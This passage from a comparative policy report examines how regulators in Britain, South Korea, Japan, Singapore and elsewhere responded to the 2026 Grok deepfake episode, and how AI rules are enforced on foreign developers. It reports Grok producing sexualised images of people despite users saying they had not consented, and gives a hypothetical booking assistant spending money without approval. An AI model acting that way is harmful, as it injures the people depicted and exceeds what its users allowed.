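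According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would audit Grok on X using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. By mid-October, Ofcom had found that users who had not proved their age could access some adult material on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) states that the age-check fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the images.

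Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (2026).

**South Korea** used its laws on online services and privacy. On 14 January the media regulator told X to submit a plan to prevent illegal content and restrict minors' access. It also asked about Grok's training data and content filters, according to AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows*. X had two weeks to answer or face a fine of up to 10 million won (about $6,900).

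The privacy regulator began a preliminary review that month. On 23 February it joined foreign counterparts in a statement on AI-generated content, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns*. Little is on the public record about what either Korean case led to.

The AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January, after the worst of the episode, but it would have made little difference had it applied earlier. The Stimson Center points out that the Act would have required a watermark on the images and imposed a small fine for leaving it out, without protecting the people in them. Korean criminal law is much tougher, with up to five years in prison for making sexually explicit deepfakes in order to distribute them, but it punishes the user and doesn't require changes to the chatbot.

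**Japan** is the only one of the four countries where the office in charge of an AI law led the response. On 16 January the government said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and report its plans. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI law, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

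Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that X had not replied by then. The AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said she would consider legal measures if the situation did not improve. There is little public information about the Japanese case after that. The working group later found that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under the Act, but 日本時事新聞's account of the group's outline does not name them, so it is unclear whether X was one of them.

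**Singapore** relied on talks with X and on its online safety codes, which require X to limit users' exposure to harmful content. On 3 February its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that IMDA was "engaging" X and that X had restricted the Grok account worldwide. In a separate written answer, MDDI (2026) said that the police had received no reports about such images as of January. An MP had asked whether the ministry would consider banning Grok. In its answer, the ministry announced neither a ban nor an order to X.

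Another MP asked later that month whether IMDA would make filters and watermarks compulsory, and how it would check models against its own governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to the government's guidelines. In March the opposition MP He Ting Ru was still asking whether the government had punished anyone, according to her party's record, *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI* (He, 2026).

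Singapore has since improved its protection for victims. In July the ministry confirmed in another parliamentary answer that the new Commissioner of Online Safety could order platforms to remove intimate images (MDDI, 2026). That power helps after someone has published a picture, but it does not stop a chatbot from making it.

### Which laws did the work

Regulators relied mostly on older laws. Ofcom, the ICO and the Korean regulators all used online safety or privacy law, and Singapore cited its online safety codes. Japan held its AI law in reserve, threatening only to issue official advice under it. China did not face the same problem because X is blocked there.

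None of the four countries can show that it caused X to change Grok. X announced its restrictions by 15 January, when several governments were already involved and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok earlier that month. Losing access to two countries with large populations may have worried X more than a letter from the Japanese government did, but the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

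The restrictions were also incomplete. On 22 January, The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026) reported that the image features were still available in the separate Grok app and on its website. These were the services that Ofcom could not investigate over the creation of illegal images. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the company was responding to where regulators had power.

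Canada got further with an ordinary privacy law. On 11 June its privacy commissioner said that xAI and X had broken federal law by launching the image tool without adequate safeguards (Singh, 2026, *xAI violated privacy law by enabling sexualized deepfakes through Grok*). A country can therefore decide that a company released a product carelessly without having an AI law, as long as it has a regulator whose law covers both the maker of the tool and the platform that spreads the results.

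The Grok episode is a fair test of how these countries respond to an ordinary, visible harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a model that could help with a cyberattack. Anyone with an X account could see the Grok pictures, while a dangerous cyber capability might be visible only to specialists with early access, and the older laws would give regulators little basis for acting on it.

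### Fines, orders and access to the market

The size of a scheme's fines is a poor guide to how well it is enforced. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the head of Ofcom's online safety work to a House of Lords committee.

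Most of Ofcom's early cases involved small services based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily. That is plausible, since they usually have British assets that courts can seize. But Ofcom can't ask a court to block a service just because it hasn't paid. It must also show a continuing breach, so it can't get a site blocked if the site has withdrawn from Britain, even if it could easily return. Griffiths suggests changing both rules and adding a power to make a company act at once in an urgent case.

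South Korea's fine for breaking its AI law is trivial for a large developer, but the Ministry of Science and ICT can also order corrections and suspend a dangerous service. Because of the grace period, the ministry has rarely used these powers, so it is hard to predict whether a company would obey.

Korea's privacy law is stronger than its AI Basic Act, so a developer with Korean users has more to fear from the privacy regulator than from the ministry that enforces the AI law. In January 2025 the privacy regulator found that Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the regulator imposed 8.3 billion won in fines and ordered the destruction of an AI model built with the data. The fines were about 277 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

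China's filing rules have a lot of force despite carrying almost no fines, because a developer can't treat being refused a filing number as a business expense, as it could a fine. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. They also mention that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the app generated.

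The CAC's 2026 campaign against 14,000 AI products suggests that even this power is uneven. The filing requirement is easier to enforce against well-known companies that depend on app stores than against small ones that can reappear under another name.

UK AISI's tests can have an effect without legal force, because a developer may fix a fault without being ordered to. But in September 2026, a request from Washington was enough to interrupt the institute's access for 17 days.

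Japan's main sanction is publicity, and the Grok case shows its limits. X was already facing criticism around the world, so Japan's rebuke added little. Japan had used the same method in 2025, when it asked OpenAI to make improvements after its video generator, Sora, produced clips that closely resembled Japanese anime.

Budgets are another clue to a government's intentions. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* puts Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 at 502.7 billion yen, with about 456 billion for developing AI and 1.1 billion, or 0.2%, for governing it. Some safety work may be funded under other headings, so the true share could be higher. But a regulator that has to judge frontier models will need more than this, even if parliament adds penalties.

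Singapore's guidance has the most force where another regulator backs it, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore does for banks. X is under a binding code with fines of up to S$1 million, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026) on Petir, the ruling party's website. The government chose to talk to the company instead of enforcing the code. This may have been realistic for a small country, because X had already changed the product worldwide, but it leaves open what Singapore would do if a company refused to talk.

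### Reaching a developer abroad

All five countries want their rules or guidance to apply to foreign companies. South Korea's Act expressly covers them. Japan's Act does not define its territorial scope, but White & Case note that it does not distinguish between domestic and foreign businesses, and that the general guideline includes overseas ones.

Japan took the same approach in August 2026 with principles on training data and intellectual property. They cover overseas operators that provide AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). A draft from December 2025 asked companies either to publish a summary of their training data and follow the other principles, or to explain why they had not. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reported that the draft rules were not legally binding.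 Voluntary rules are easy to extend to overseas companies because nobody has to enforce them.

To enforce its rules, a country needs something within its reach: an office, money, local customers, or a company, such as an app store or internet provider, that can cut the service off. China relies on such companies, so it hardly needs the developer's cooperation. Britain can do something similar under the Online Safety Act, but only through a court and only in serious cases. Griffiths adds that some services incorporate in places with secretive company registers to avoid enforcement, and that a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment.

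Foreign companies sometimes comply with modest demands. The Chinese developer DeepSeek voluntarily suspended its service in South Korea and made corrections after the privacy regulator began investigating it in February 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*). DeepSeek had a reason to cooperate, because the regulator could have made it hard for the company to return to the market.

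Because a foreign developer's local representative can't change the model, regulators may be tempted to act against the local firm that builds on it. This works for faults the firm can fix, such as a booking assistant that spends money without the user's approval. But it is unfair and probably useless when the model itself has a dangerous capability, because the firm could only stop using the model, and everyone else would still have it.

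The five countries also differ in how much a developer would lose by leaving. A company might accept costly demands to stay in Japan or Britain but leave Singapore over the same demands. This supports Singapore's preference for tests that companies can use elsewhere. It also suggests that Japan, with tens of millions of X users, has more bargaining power than it uses in its present law.

### What comparative studies can measure

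Published comparisons tend to cover one tool or a couple of legal systems. Araujo and colleagues compared three safety institutes in 2024 and found that such bodies do not regulate, which is still true. But their comparison predates the Korean and Japanese AI laws and covers only institutes, so it can't show how testing and law work together.

Park's comparison of the Korean Act with the EU's is more detailed. He read the guidelines alongside the law and so found the gap in protection for job applicants, which would not appear in a simple list of countries with AI laws. His method shows what companies have to do and where the text is unclear. It can't show how many companies comply, and Korea has had almost no enforcement to study.

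Law firms cover more countries in less depth. White & Case, for example, tracks AI regulation in Japan and 31 other jurisdictions. Such trackers are useful for finding out which rules exist, but comparing countries by the number of rules would be misleading. Japan has a full AI law and Britain has none, yet Britain has the better-equipped testing institute, and Ofcom can demand answers from X.

Comparing responses to the same event seems more promising. In the Grok case, Ofcom contacted X nine days before the Korean media regulator did. Such dates are easy to check, but they measure speed rather than results, and the slower countries may have had fewer victims. The case also covers only one company and one kind of harm. A useful study would need a dozen such cases, including some that never made the news.

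Enforcement records don't show when a foreign developer decides not to enter China because of the filing requirement, or when a developer quietly fixes a fault after UK AISI reports it. Counting fines and takedowns would therefore understate the effect of the Chinese and British schemes, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.
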